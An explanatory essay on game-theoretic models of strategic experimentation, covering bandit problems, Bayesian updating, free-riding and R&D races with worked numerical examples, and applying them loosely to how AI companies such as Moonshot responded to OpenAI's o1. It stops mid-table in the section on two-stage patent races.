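# Strategic experimentation and what AI developers learn from a rival's visible progress

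## What does it mean to learn from a rival's experiment?

Strategic experimentation is the study, within game theory, of people or firms who face the same uncertain project and can watch each other try it. Each attempt uses resources, and its result gives all of them evidence about whether the project can work at all. Economists developed models of this with drug trials, oil exploration and research races in mind. AI developers also watch their rivals, as they did when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and during the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in 2025. Applying the economic models to them is an analogy, and we need evidence to judge how well it fits.

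Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with a chatbot named Kimi, offers a smaller case of this kind of decision. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Moonshot could put researchers and chips into the same line of work or stay with methods it already understood, and it chose to pursue reasoning. Jiang's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot* described a new version of Kimi with problem-solving abilities like those of o1. Moonshot then built a mathematics model, K0-math. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* reported that, in the company's own tests, K0-math reached 90% of the score of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, on one set of hard problems and 83% on another. By January 2025 Moonshot was claiming that its next model, Kimi k1.5, matched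 or exceeded o1, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025).

Moonshot may have had the work under way before o1 appeared, so the order of events does not prove that o1 changed anyone's mind there. But any laboratory in that position has to judge how likely o1 was to appear if others can reproduce the method, and how likely it was to appear if its success depended on something only OpenAI had.

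### The two-armed bandit

A one-armed bandit is a slot machine, and a two-armed bandit is an imaginary one with two levers. The gambler does not know how well at least one of the levers pays. William Thompson posed the underlying problem in 1933 because he was concerned about patients in medical trials run without regard to results as they came in. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Bandit Problems* describes it as the problem of someone trying to make good decisions and improve his information at the same time.

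In the research version, the safe arm is a known alternative with a sure return, and the risky arm is a project that may be worthless. A player experiments when it spends effort on the risky arm without knowing whether the project is feasible. Its belief is the probability it assigns to the project being feasible.

Suppose the safe arm pays nothing and each trial of the risky arm costs 1. Each trial has a 20% chance of success if the project is feasible and no chance if it isn't. A success pays 10, so a project known to be feasible earns 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 per period on average. A player with belief *p* expects 2*p* − 1 from the next trial taken alone, which is a loss whenever *p* is below 50%.

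A player who thinks ahead will nevertheless go on for a while below 50%. After one success it would know that the project is feasible and could collect 1 per period from then on. If it values money next period at 0.9 of money today, that future stream is worth 9, and the chance that the next trial opens it is 0.2*p*. The last trial worth making is the one at which

2*p* − 1 + 0.2*p* × 9 = 0,

which gives *p* ≈ 26%. This is the player's cut-off belief. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, derive the general formula from the same comparison, between one last experiment and the safe arm for ever.

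Now suppose the player starts at 50% and fails five times in a row. Its belief falls to about 25%, just under the cut-off, and it stops. If the project was feasible, stopping was a mistake that the player will never discover by itself. Playing the safe arm yields no information about the risky one, so the player's belief stays at 25% and it never has a reason to go back. The probability of five straight failures on a feasible project is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so even a player who follows the best available policy abandons a feasible project about a third of the time.

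Some good projects are provably lost in this way, even when there are several players. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who each have a copy of the same two-armed bandit. Even if the players cooperate fully, they sometimes give up a good arm, though less often when the safe alternative yields less, when they are more patient, or when there are more of them. A rival also matters because, once a firm has quit, its belief can change only if someone else is still trying and the firm can see what happens.

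### One update by hand

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a belief of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The rule then reads:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the project is feasible, divided by its probability if the project is not.

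Suppose a laboratory thinks a new training method has a 20% chance of working with the resources it has. A rival then demonstrates a strong result. The laboratory judges that such a demonstration had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the method would work for the laboratory too, and a 10% chance if it would not. The second figure is above zero because test scores can overstate a model's ability and the rival may have had unusual data. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the laboratory's odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 60%.

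Failures lower the odds that a project is feasible. In the bandit above, a failed trial has probability 0.8 on a feasible project and probability 1 on an infeasible one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8. If everyone sees all results, a rival's failure counts as much as one's own, so one failure at each of two laboratories multiplies the odds by 0.64. But the calculation requires knowing that the rival tried. If a laboratory never worked on the method, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

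The other extreme is a conclusive breakthrough, a success that could not have happened on an infeasible project. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then zero, so any player who gave the project some chance of being feasible becomes certain that it is. Keller and colleagues assume breakthroughs of this kind, and also that the risky arm is either good for every player or bad for every player. One of their examples is an untapped oil field that several companies can explore, where the first strike by any company shows all of them that the field has oil.

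An AI release is weaker evidence than an oil strike because a smaller company may not be able to do what OpenAI did with its chips, data and staff. "Feasible" therefore has to mean feasible for the company making the decision. The more plausible it is that a rival's success depended on something the observer lacks, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1. Nobody can calculate that ratio from benchmark scores alone, and much of the disagreement over what a release proved is about how large the ratio is.

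### Why observers go on disagreeing

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after an observation equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Observers who agree on the likelihood ratio therefore move by the same amount on this scale wherever they started. With a ratio of 6 the shift is 1.79 in natural logarithms:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
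|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 9 | 1.79 |
| 20% | 60% | 40 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 | 1.79 |

The second and third observers' odds still differ by a factor of four, and shared evidence won't change that factor as long as they agree on how much each piece should shift the odds. Their percentages will converge if a lot of evidence points one way, because both will end up near 0% or near 100%, but one or two releases will rarely be enough.

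Suppose all three observers in the table have the cut-off of 26% from the earlier example. After the demonstration, the observer who started at 2% still stays out, the one at 20% begins experimenting, and the one at 50% continues experimenting. An outsider watching their budgets would conclude that the demonstration had convinced only one laboratory, although all three saw the same evidence. An unchanged research plan is therefore weak evidence that a company learned nothing, and a change may reflect how close the company was to its cut-off more than how strong the evidence was.

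Disagreement over the likelihood ratio, by contrast, can move two laboratories further apart each time they see the same evidence, even if both follow Bayes' rule. Suppose both start at 50%. The first assigns a rival's demonstration a ratio of 6 and moves to 86%. The second suspects that a company with a truly general method would have kept quiet about it for longer, so it assigns a ratio of 0.8 and moves to 44%. If each uses the same ratio for a second demonstration, they move to 97% and 39%.

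Rational players can come to disagree about a project when they see results but not effort, as Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) describe in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*. Suppose two partners are each supposed to run one trial, but one secretly does nothing, and no success appears. Each failed trial multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.8. The partner who ran a trial believes that two have failed and multiplies the odds by 0.64, while the idle partner knows there was only one and multiplies by 0.8. If both started at 50%, the first is now at 39% and the second at 44%. Bonatti and Hörner, in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, analyse a related game in which the only possible news is a public breakdown that reveals the project to be a failure. When effort is hidden, the players disagree in equilibrium, and they would be better off if they could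 see each other's actions.

### Two effects of a rival's success

So far a rival's success has mattered only as evidence. This effect of one player's results on what the others know is called the information externality. In the model of Keller and colleagues, one player's actions affect another's earnings only through beliefs. For example, when a second oil company strikes oil, there is just as much left for the first.

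When firms compete, one firm's success usually leaves less for the others, because the winner may take the patent, the customers or the best staff. The effect of one player's success on what the others can still earn is called a payoff externality. Hörner and Skrzypacz defend leaving it out of models as a way to isolate the incentives that come from information, but they also call the restriction severe from an economic point of view, since firms that enter the same market have to share its profits.

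Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991) puts both effects into one model. The firms do not know the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that research succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm is less likely to win, which is always bad for it. But the firm also thinks, as Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?", because it has learned that the work may be easier than it feared.

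In another illustrative example, a laboratory would have to spend 24 on a project that would earn it 100 if feasible, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. The expected return is 20, so it stays out. Then a rival's demonstration raises its estimate to 60%. If the laboratory could still earn more than 40, the project is now worth starting, since 0.6 × 40 = 24. If the rival's lead has cut the prize to 30, the expected return falls to 18, even though the laboratory is three times as confident that the project would work.

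For a laboratory that was already at 90%, the same demonstration raises the belief only to 98%. It had little left to learn, so a fall of more than about 8% in the prize outweighs everything the news was worth. The same release can thus draw in a doubter and discourage a believer. (The calculation treats the project as a single bet and ignores the value of being able to stop halfway, which would favour starting in both cases.)

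Unlike a success, a rival's failure makes the project look less promising but leaves the prize available. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) finds that as a race continues without success, firms grow more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may drop out. For any given belief about the project's prospects, though, each firm tends to spend more when it has more competitors. Beliefs also change at a different speed when more firms are in the race, so the number of competitors alone does not determine whether spending over time is higher or lower.

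### Equilibrium, and where the models come from

Each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, so these models need an equilibrium concept, and most use Markov perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's effort depends only on the current state, which here is the shared belief. Starting from any belief, no player could do better by switching to another plan. Players therefore cannot punish a rival for past shirking, which affects later effort only through the shared belief.

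This line of work begins with a single decision-maker in Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974). The paper treats a seller who does not know the demand for his product as a gambler choosing between the levers of a slot machine, where each lever is a price. It shows that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn the truth about his market. In 1991 Choi added learning about difficulty to models of research races. Bolton and Harris's *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) then gave several players the same bandit and let each see the others' results. This makes information a public good, so players are tempted to rely on others' experiments, but a player may also experiment more now to bring forward the experiments of others. In their model, good and bad news arrives continuously in small amounts, which makes the mathematics hard. Keller, Rady and Cripps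 instead assumed rare, conclusive breakthroughs. The players' shared belief that a breakthrough is possible falls along a known path until one occurs, and then there is nothing left to learn, so the equilibria have explicit formulas. Twenty years later, Renault and colleagues still call this the workhorse model of the field.

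## How much do players free-ride when every result is public?

Keller and colleagues model situations in which all players see each other's trials. In one of their examples, health authorities in different regions each decide what share of their patients gets a new drug, which may be little better than a placebo, and what share stays on an established one. If the authorities exchange their results, each learns from patients it never treated, so each has a reason to leave testing the new drug to the others. Players free-ride when they experiment less because they can learn from others' results. We can use the model to calculate how much this reduces research.

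### How beliefs move

There are *N* players. Each has one unit of effort per year and can divide it between the two arms in any proportion. The other quantities are:

- *s*, the yearly return on the safe arm;
- *λ*, the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that one full-time player has a breakthrough on a feasible project;
- *g*, the average yearly return on the risky arm if the project is feasible, equal to *λ* times the average value of a breakthrough;
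- *r*, the yearly rate at which players discount future money;
- *p*, the shared belief that the project is feasible;
- *K*, the total effort that all players together put into the risky arm at a given moment.

An infeasible project never yields anything, and *s* lies between zero and *g*. After a breakthrough on a feasible project, everyone can keep having breakthroughs and earning from them, unlike in a race for a single prize.

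The running example uses *s* = 1, *g* = 3, *λ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, with a starting belief of 50%. A player who works full time on a feasible project waits an average of two years for a breakthrough, and each breakthrough is worth 6.

Suppose a short time *dt* passes without a breakthrough. On a feasible project the probability of this is 1 − *Kλdt*, and on an infeasible one it is 1. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

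*p* + *dp* = *p*(1 − *Kλdt*) / (1 − *pKλdt*).

Subtracting *p* from both sides, and dropping terms that are negligible when *dt* is very small, leaves

*dp* = −*Kλp*(1 − *p*)*dt*.

A breakthrough raises the belief to 1 immediately. Until one arrives, the belief falls, and it falls faster when more people are working. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, so the lack of a breakthrough moves an undecided player most and has little effect on one who is nearly sure either way. In the example, with two full-time players, the belief initially falls at 25 percentage points a year.

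The same rule is simpler in odds. Every player-year without a breakthrough (one player working full time for a year) multiplies the odds by e^(−*λ*), or about 0.61 in the example. The belief after a run of failures therefore depends only on the total number of player-years. If the players stop at some belief, the amount of research they have done by then is

(1/*λ*) × ln(starting odds / odds at the stop).

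Keller and colleagues distinguish this amount of research from its intensity, *K*. Two groups can do the same amount of research but take very different lengths of time to do it.

### When a group should stop

Suppose first that the players cooperate and want to maximise their average payoff. At the cut-off belief they are indifferent between stopping now and having one player work for one more short interval *dt*, after which they stop if nothing has happened. The extra work gives up *s dt* and brings in *gp dt* on average, so its net cost is (*s* − *gp*)*dt*. With probability *λp dt* it produces a breakthrough. All *N* players can then move from *s* to *g* for good, and a permanent gain of *g* − *s* a year is worth (*g* − *s*)/*r* today. Setting the cost equal to the group's expected gain gives

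*s* − *gp* = *Nλp*(*g* − *s*)/*r*.

Solving for *p*, and writing *μ* for *r*/*λ*, gives the formula of Keller and colleagues:

*p\**(*N*) = *μs* / ((*μ* + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + *μs*).

The number *μ* measures the players' impatience relative to the speed of discovery. It is high when they discount the future heavily or when breakthroughs are rare, and a high *μ* makes them give up sooner. Increasing the number of players, *N*, lowers the cut-off because more players profit if an experiment works, while its cost stays the same.

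In the example, a permanent gain of 2 a year is worth 20, and the indifference condition becomes 1 − 3*p* = 10*Np*. The cut-off is therefore 1/(3 + 10*N*), which is 1/13 (7.7%) for one player and 1/23 (4.3%) for two who cooperate. The lone player starts at even odds and stops when the odds fall to 1 to 12, after ln(12)/0.5 ≈ 5.0 years. The pair continues until the odds are 1 to 22, which takes about 6.2 player-years, or 3.1 calendar years because both are working.

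A player who looked only at current returns would stop at *s*/*g*, or 33%, after 1.4 years. Below 33%, the risky arm yields less on average than the safe one, so all work there is an investment in information. The pair's extra research also reduces the risk of abandoning a good project. The lone player abandons a feasible project with probability 1/12, or about 8%, and the cooperating pair with probability 1/22, or about 5%.

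### What self-interested players do

At a belief of 1/18, which lies between the two cut-offs, a player who works on the risky arm loses income at a rate of 0.83 a year. The prospect of a breakthrough is worth 0.56 a year to that player and the same amount to the other. The total of 1.11 exceeds the lost income, so the pair should go on. But when the players act separately, neither will do the work, because each would give up 0.83 a year for a prospect worth only 0.56 to them.

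Keller and colleagues prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of their game is inefficient because players free-ride. Close to the cooperative cut-off, one more experiment benefits each of the *N* players by only about 1/*N* of the payoff that the player running it gives up.

At slightly higher beliefs, a player would work if the other did not, but would rather watch if the other worked full time. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both players behave alike, each therefore divides its effort between the two arms so that the other is just indifferent between them.

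In the example, both players work full time as long as the belief is above about 25%. Below that, by the formula of Keller and colleagues, each gives only 36% of its effort to the project at a belief of 20%, 11% at 15%, and about 1% at 10%. As a result, the pair takes about 17 years of failure to get from a belief of 50% to one of 10%, compared with 4.4 years for a lone player.

The pair's belief keeps falling towards 1/13 without reaching it, so over unlimited time the two players together do the same 5.0 player-years of research that one would have done alone. Adding a third or a tenth player would not increase the total either, because the stopping point in the symmetric equilibrium does not depend on *N*. Ten players who cooperated would do about 9.2 player-years, but in the symmetric equilibrium their total stays below 5.0.

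A larger group can even work more slowly. At a belief of 20%, a lone player works full time, but two players together supply 0.72 of a full-time effort and ten supply only 0.40. Each player in a larger group has more free information to wait for. Ten players also start to hold back earlier than two do, at a belief of 32% instead of 25%.

Having other players around still does not make anyone worse off than playing alone, since a player can always ignore the others and follow the plan they would use alone. While the research proceeds slowly, the players earn the safe return with most of their effort. They are worse off only compared with what they could have earned by cooperating.

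### Why simple cut-offs fail and taking turns helps

A lone player's best plan is a single cut-off belief. Keller and colleagues show that two players have no equilibrium in which each follows such a plan, even if their cut-offs differ.

To see why, suppose that player A intends to quit early and leave player B to work alone down to 1/13. At a belief of 24%, A would then expect a payoff equivalent to 1.32 a year, and B, who bears the cost, would expect 1.21. These payoffs show how much each player values information. A player who rests while one rival works gets the safe return plus the rival's information for free. If that information were worth exactly what it costs to produce, the player's payoff would be *s* + (*s* − *gp*), or 1.28 at this belief. A expects more than that, so information is worth more to A than it costs, and A should keep working instead of quitting, even if B works too.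 B expects less than 1.28, so B should rest while A works.

The two players can resolve this by swapping roles. In the most unequal equilibrium of this type, both work full time until the belief has fallen to 25.4%. B then rests while A works alone until it reaches 23.2%. After that, A rests while B works alone until research ends, 3.9 years after the start. Of the 5.0 player-years of work, B does 3.7 and A does 1.3.

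That is still better on average than the symmetric equilibrium, in which both players experiment only part-time at low beliefs. If the players swap more often, they share the work more evenly, so both remain willing to work full time at somewhat lower beliefs and they acquire the same information sooner. The table compares the arrangements for the running example. The last column shows the expected payoff per player at the start, as an equivalent yearly income. The safe arm alone would give 1.

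| Arrangement | Belief at which research stops | Player-years without success | Years until it stops | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 7.7% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.753 |
| Two players, symmetric equilibrium | approaches 7.7% | approaches 5.0 | never quite stops | 1.794 |
| Two players, most unequal turns | 7.7% | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.817 |
| Two players who cooperate | 4.3% | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.834 |

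In this example, the symmetric equilibrium brings the players about half of what they could gain by cooperating instead of each working alone, and even very unequal turns bring them nearly four fifths. These fractions depend on the values of *s*, *g*, *λ* and *r*. For any values, the amount of research stays at the lone player's level as long as the players change roles only a limited number of times. One player must then be the last to work, and that player stops where a lone player would because they expect no help afterwards.

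Keller and colleagues also found a way round this. If the players take ever shorter turns, switching infinitely often within a finite time, nobody has the last turn. Each works a little because the other will then work a little. A player who skips a turn leaves the belief above the level at which the other's turn begins, so the other doesn't start. Research can then continue almost to the cooperative cut-off, though slowly, because only one player works at a time. This result depends on treating time as continuous. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, point out that these equilibria have no counterpart when players can change their actions only at fixed intervals, however short.

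### When a success leaves room for doubt

Free-riding reduces players' effort, but an encouragement effect can increase it. A player experiments more because its results may lead others to experiment later and produce results it can use. Bolton and Harris described this effect in their 1999 model. The effect is absent from the model of Keller and colleagues, which is why nobody works below the lone player's cut-off in the symmetric equilibrium.

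Encouragement occurs only if a player's experiment makes others more likely to work on the project later and their work is then of some value to the first player. These conditions can't both hold when breakthroughs are conclusive. The first player can bring discouraged players back only by having a breakthrough, but then everyone knows that the project is feasible and the first player has nothing left to learn from them.

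If good news is weaker, both conditions can hold. In the model of Bolton and Harris, a good week at one player's risky arm makes everybody a little more hopeful but doesn't prove that the arm is good. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, get a similar result by changing the model of conclusive breakthroughs slightly, so that an infeasible project also produces successes, but less often. If the hazard rate is *λ*₁ on a feasible project and *λ*₀ on an infeasible one, a success multiplies the odds that the project is feasible by *λ*₁/*λ*₀. Between successes, the belief falls as before, with *λ*₁ − *λ*₀ in place of *λ*.

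Hörner and colleagues give a numerical example with five players in which *λ*₁ is 1 and *λ*₀ is 0.2, so each success multiplies the odds by five. A lone player would give up at a belief of 45.5%. If a player in the group of five has a success at 45.2%, the belief rises to about 80%, and all five players then work full time. There is still about a 20% chance that the project is worthless, so the other four players' results are useful to the player who had the success. A lone player would have to keep testing the project alone. The expected help makes the experiment worth more to a group member, who is therefore willing to try at a belief where a lone player would have stopped.

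In this example, the encouragement effect is small and free-riding is much stronger. In the symmetric equilibrium, the five players begin to hold back at 57.1%, well before one player alone would stop. They stop at 45.0%, half a percentage point later than the lone player, although they should continue to 27.0% if they cooperated.

Keller and Rady prove that the encouragement effect appears in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model, whereas Bolton and Harris had established it only for the symmetric one. They also find that taking turns works better when breakthroughs are inconclusive. In the earlier model with conclusive breakthroughs, the last player to experiment is worse off just above the cut-off than in the symmetric equilibrium, because it bears all the cost at the end. With inconclusive breakthroughs, players who swap roles often enough can all do better than in the symmetric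 equilibrium, including the last one to experiment.

The group could try to keep that last player working for longer by promising it an easier time after a success. In two-player examples that Keller and Rady calculated, the last player did keep working at lower beliefs, but at higher beliefs the other player started resting earlier because their payoffs had moved further apart. Keller and Rady conjecture that no single equilibrium gives the best average payoff at every belief.

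The encouragement effect also depends on impatience. Players who discount the future care about when information arrives, and a pioneer hopes to get the others to produce it sooner. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) studies players who do not discount the future and who also receive a little free background information. Their best choice at any moment depends on the current belief and what the others are doing now, not on the others' future effort, so they free-ride on each other but do not encourage each other. When results are not public, the chance to hide failures can also create encouragement.

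An AI release is weaker evidence than an oil strike, so it resembles the inconclusive successes in Keller and Rady's model. The analogy supports only a limited conclusion: if other companies' follow-up work would help the company that went first, publishing a promising but doubtful result has a benefit that the model with conclusive breakthroughs leaves out.

### When players can punish each other

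All the results so far assume Markov perfect equilibrium, in which players cannot punish past shirking. Hörner and colleagues found that this restriction accounts for much of the inefficiency, and in some cases all of it.

Most of the constructed equilibria have two phases. In the normal phase, all players use only the risky arm as long as the belief is above a low threshold. If one player fails to do so, everyone moves to a punishment phase and uses the risky arm only when the belief is very high. A public random draw decides when they return to the normal phase.

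When the belief is just above the cooperative cut-off, a player who rests in a Markov equilibrium saves the full cost of its own experiment, and the group loses only that experiment. Under threat of punishment, resting may also stop all the others from experimenting. If the player would not then continue alone, its decision to rest ends the research for everyone. It must then weigh the cost of one experiment against the value of all of them, which is the same trade-off the group faces, so it experiments.

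While one player rests, the others are still working, and one of them may have a success, which raises the players' belief that the risky arm is good. If that belief rises far enough, the shirker will want to use the risky arm even without help. The others can then no longer reduce its payoff to that of the safe arm, which weakens their threat to punish shirking.

This leads to the condition for full efficiency. When news comes only as separate successes, write *j*(*p*) for the belief after a success that occurs at belief *p*. Efficient equilibria exist if and only if

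*j*(*p\**(*N*)) ≤ *p\**(1).

The condition is that a success at the belief where a cooperating group would give up must raise the belief no higher than the point where a lone player would give up. Both cut-offs come from the model with inconclusive successes, whose formulas differ from the one above. The condition always fails if a success multiplies the odds by *N* or more, so with two players each success must less than double the odds. Greater patience and more players make the condition easier to meet.

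In the five-player example, a success multiplies the odds by five, so the players cannot achieve full efficiency. A success at the cooperative cut-off of 27% would raise the belief to about 65%, far above the lone player's cut-off of 45.5%. Punishment still keeps all five players working until the belief falls to 39.9%, compared with 45.0% in the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

Efficiency is always possible when news also arrives continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, even if the continuous part is faint compared with the noise. The belief then moves mostly in tiny steps, so after a little good news it is still in the range where a lone player would stop. The inefficiency that Bolton and Harris found therefore comes from the restriction on strategies.

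Conclusive breakthroughs are the opposite case, because after one everybody uses the risky arm for ever, whatever anyone did before, so no punishment is possible. Hörner and colleagues confirm that players then cannot sustain research below the cut-off at which a lone player would stop. But their players can reach that cut-off quickly, with everyone working full time until they are almost there.

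In the running example, history-dependent strategies let the two players do their 5.0 player-years of research in 2.5 years. This raises the average payoff to 1.825, compared with 1.794 in the symmetric equilibrium and 1.834 under full cooperation. So nearly four fifths of what the pair loses by free-riding comes from working too slowly, which these strategies can prevent. The remaining loss, about a fifth, comes from stopping too early and persists even with these strategies. At least for these numbers, measuring only how much research a group does before it gives up would miss most of the loss from free-riding.

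Hörner and colleagues also consider projects where the only possible news is bad, such as a breakdown that shows a technology to be unsafe. They conjecture, without a full proof, that efficiency is possible here too. A breakdown makes all players more pessimistic, and a quiet spell barely changes their beliefs, so in either case the other players can still carry out the threat to stop experimenting.

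These results show what can happen in equilibrium, but they don't establish what companies will do. They hold in the limit as the interval between decisions shrinks to zero, and a company that reviews its research budget every few months may be far from that limit. Hörner and colleagues warn that dividing time into periods differently might give different results. The players in their model must also see each other's effort, because otherwise they can't tell whether another player shirked or was unlucky.

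The threat of punishment may also not be credible. Punishment hurts those who carry it out, and once it has begun, they would all gain by agreeing to forget the offence and return to work. If everyone expects this, the threat deters no one. The slow symmetric equilibrium and the efficient one are both consistent with rational play, so we cannot predict from theory alone which will occur. *Bandits in the lab* (2021) studied the question with experimental subjects.

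### Unequal players

The players have been identical so far, which is partly why they have such trouble settling who should do the work. Real competitors often differ in what they would earn without the new project. An established company may have a profitable product to fall back on, while a start-up has little.

Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, study two players who face conclusive breakthroughs and have different safe returns. An equilibrium in which both players use simple cut-offs exists if and only if the difference in safe returns is large enough. In that equilibrium, the player with the better safe option experiments less.

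Suppose the start-up in the running example still has a safe return of 1, but the established company now has a safe return of 2. If the project is feasible, it pays 3 a year, so both would want to adopt it. On its own, the established company would research the project until its belief that the project is feasible fell from 50% to 25%, which would take 2.2 years.

The start-up will work alone until its belief falls to 1/13, and the established company knows this. Applying the same equations to the two unequal companies together gives an equilibrium in which the established company works on the project only if its belief is above about 53%. At a starting belief of 50%, it does no research. It goes on earning 2 a year from its existing business, watches the start-up, and adopts the new technology if the start-up has a breakthrough.

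The established company quits first for two reasons. It forgoes more by experimenting, so it would quit earlier even if there were no start-up. It can also rely on the start-up to continue the work, which raises its cut-off from 25% to 53%. The start-up can't do the same, because nobody would continue after it stopped. The two companies don't need to swap roles, as identical players do, because the one that wants to quit first also has the better reason to quit.

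Das and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why new technologies often come from start-ups rather than market leaders. They derive the explanation from a theorem and offer no data on firms. It also assumes that the market leader can adopt the start-up's discovery and profit from it as much as if it had made the discovery itself. A leader that expected to be shut out would have a stronger reason to do its own research.

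*Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2020) studies the same two-player game but gives the players different technologies for exploring the risky arm. There is always an equilibrium in which the player with the inferior technology uses a simple cut-off. All Markov perfect equilibria lead to the same amount of experimentation, as they did for identical players who switch roles a limited number of times, but they differ in how fast the players are likely to complete it.

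## What changes when the first to succeed takes the prize?

In the exponential bandit model, a player who sees someone else have a breakthrough can switch to the risky arm and earn as much from it as the discoverer does. A firm racing for a patent also learns from a rival's progress, but that progress puts the firm behind. Choi modelled such a race in 1991, and economists have since used related models to study whether races lead to too much or too little research.

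### Learning from a rival who is ahead

The firms in Choi's race must complete an intermediate stage before the final discovery, and they don't know the hazard rate. Earlier economists had mostly assumed that firms did know it, and in their models a firm that fell behind had nothing to gain from its rival's progress. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) studied firms whose hazard rate depends on how long they have been doing research. If both firms would lose money by racing all the way to the discovery, a firm with even a tiny head start keeps the other out. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) found a milder effect in a two-stage race, where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder still if the follower catches up.

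Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* summarises Choi's model, in which a rival's success is also evidence about how hard the work is. If this evidence encourages the follower more than falling behind discourages it, the follower speeds up, whereas in older models it slowed down or quit.

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, give an example from physics. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller announced that they had found superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. Physicists concluded that other such materials might exist. After another team presented one that worked at about 90 kelvin, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field.

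Hussain describes a similar rush into cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had not verified their experiment, because they feared an Italian team would get there first. Many laboratories tried to repeat it, most failed, and research on cold fusion shrank to a small, steady level. At the time of the announcement, the other laboratories had no sure way to tell this case from the superconductor case, and they started work in response to both.

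These episodes fit Choi's account but don't test it, because fame and funding would also have drawn people in, and a follower can speed up without learning anything about difficulty. Hussain mentions a model in which firms build up knowledge over time and the follower may work harder as the leader pulls ahead.

### A two-stage race in numbers

A small example, much simpler than Choi's model, shows when a rival's success helps the follower. Two firms must each complete two stages. Research costs nothing, both firms always work equally hard, and the first to finish gets a prize worth 1 while the other gets nothing. The hazard rate is the same for both firms and both stages. It is either 0.5 a year, so a stage takes two years on average, or 0.05 a year, so it takes twenty. The firms discount the future at 10% a year.

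Suppose first that they know the hazard rate *λ*. Let *a* be today's value of a payment of 1 that a firm receives if it has the next success, and loses if its rival has it. With a discount rate of *r*,

*a* = *λ* / (*r* + 2*λ*).

This is 0.5/1.1 = 0.4545 at the high rate and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 at the low one. We can now work backwards from the end of the race:

- If both firms are at stage two, the next success wins, so each firm's position is worth *a*.
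- A firm that is one stage behind must have the next success to draw level and then another to win. Its position is worth *a* × *a* = *a*².
- A firm that is one stage ahead wins if it has the next success and is level if its rival does. Its position is worth *a* + *a*².
- At the start, the next success puts a firm either ahead or behind, so its position is worth *a*(*a* + *a*²) + *a* × *a*² = *a*² + 2*a*³.

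| Value of the firm's position | High rate (0.5) | Low rate (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 0.3944 | 0.0938 |
| One stage behind | 0.2066 | 0.0625 |

Without discounting, *a* would be 1/2 and these values would be the chances of winning, which fall from 1/2 to 1/4 when the rival passes stage one. With discounting, the follower is also worse off after the rival passes, whichever rate is the true one, as long as it already knew the rate.

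Now suppose that the firm doesn't know the rate and believes with probability 0.1 that it is the high one. Before anything happens, its expected value is

0.1 × 0.3944 + 0.9 × 0.0938 = 0.124.

Then the rival passes stage one. A success at any given moment is ten times as likely at the high rate as at the low one, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The firm's odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, which is a belief of 0.526. Its expected value is now

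0.526 × 0.2066 + 0.474 × 0.0625 = 0.138.

The firm is better off than before, even though its chance of winning has halved. If it had started with a belief of 0.3, the rival's success would have left it slightly worse off. The success would have raised its belief to 0.811 but lowered its expected value from 0.3 × 0.3944 + 0.7 × 0.0938 = 0.184 to 0.811 × 0.2066 + 0.189 × 0.0625 = 0.179.

With these numbers, the follower gains from its rival's success if its belief beforehand was between about 4% and 28%. A firm above that range had less to learn. A firm below it remains too pessimistic for the news to help much. A belief of 2%, for example, rises only to 17%. The gain depends entirely on discounting. If the firms did not mind waiting, a fast race would be worth no more than a slow one, and the rival's success would always halve the follower's expected value.

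So far the firms' effort has been fixed. To see whether the follower would want to speed up, suppose that it can double its effort for a short time while everyone else carries on as before. The benefit per year is the hazard rate multiplied by the improvement in the firm's position if it succeeds. If the firms know that the rate is the high one, this benefit follows the pattern Grossman and Shapiro found. It is 0.13 at the start. After one firm passes stage one, it is 0.17 for the leader and 0.12 for the follower, and it rises to 0.27 for both if the follower catches up.

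If the firms don't know the rate, the result is quite different:

| Belief before the rival's success | Follower's expected value | Yearly benefit of doubling its effort |
|---|---|---|
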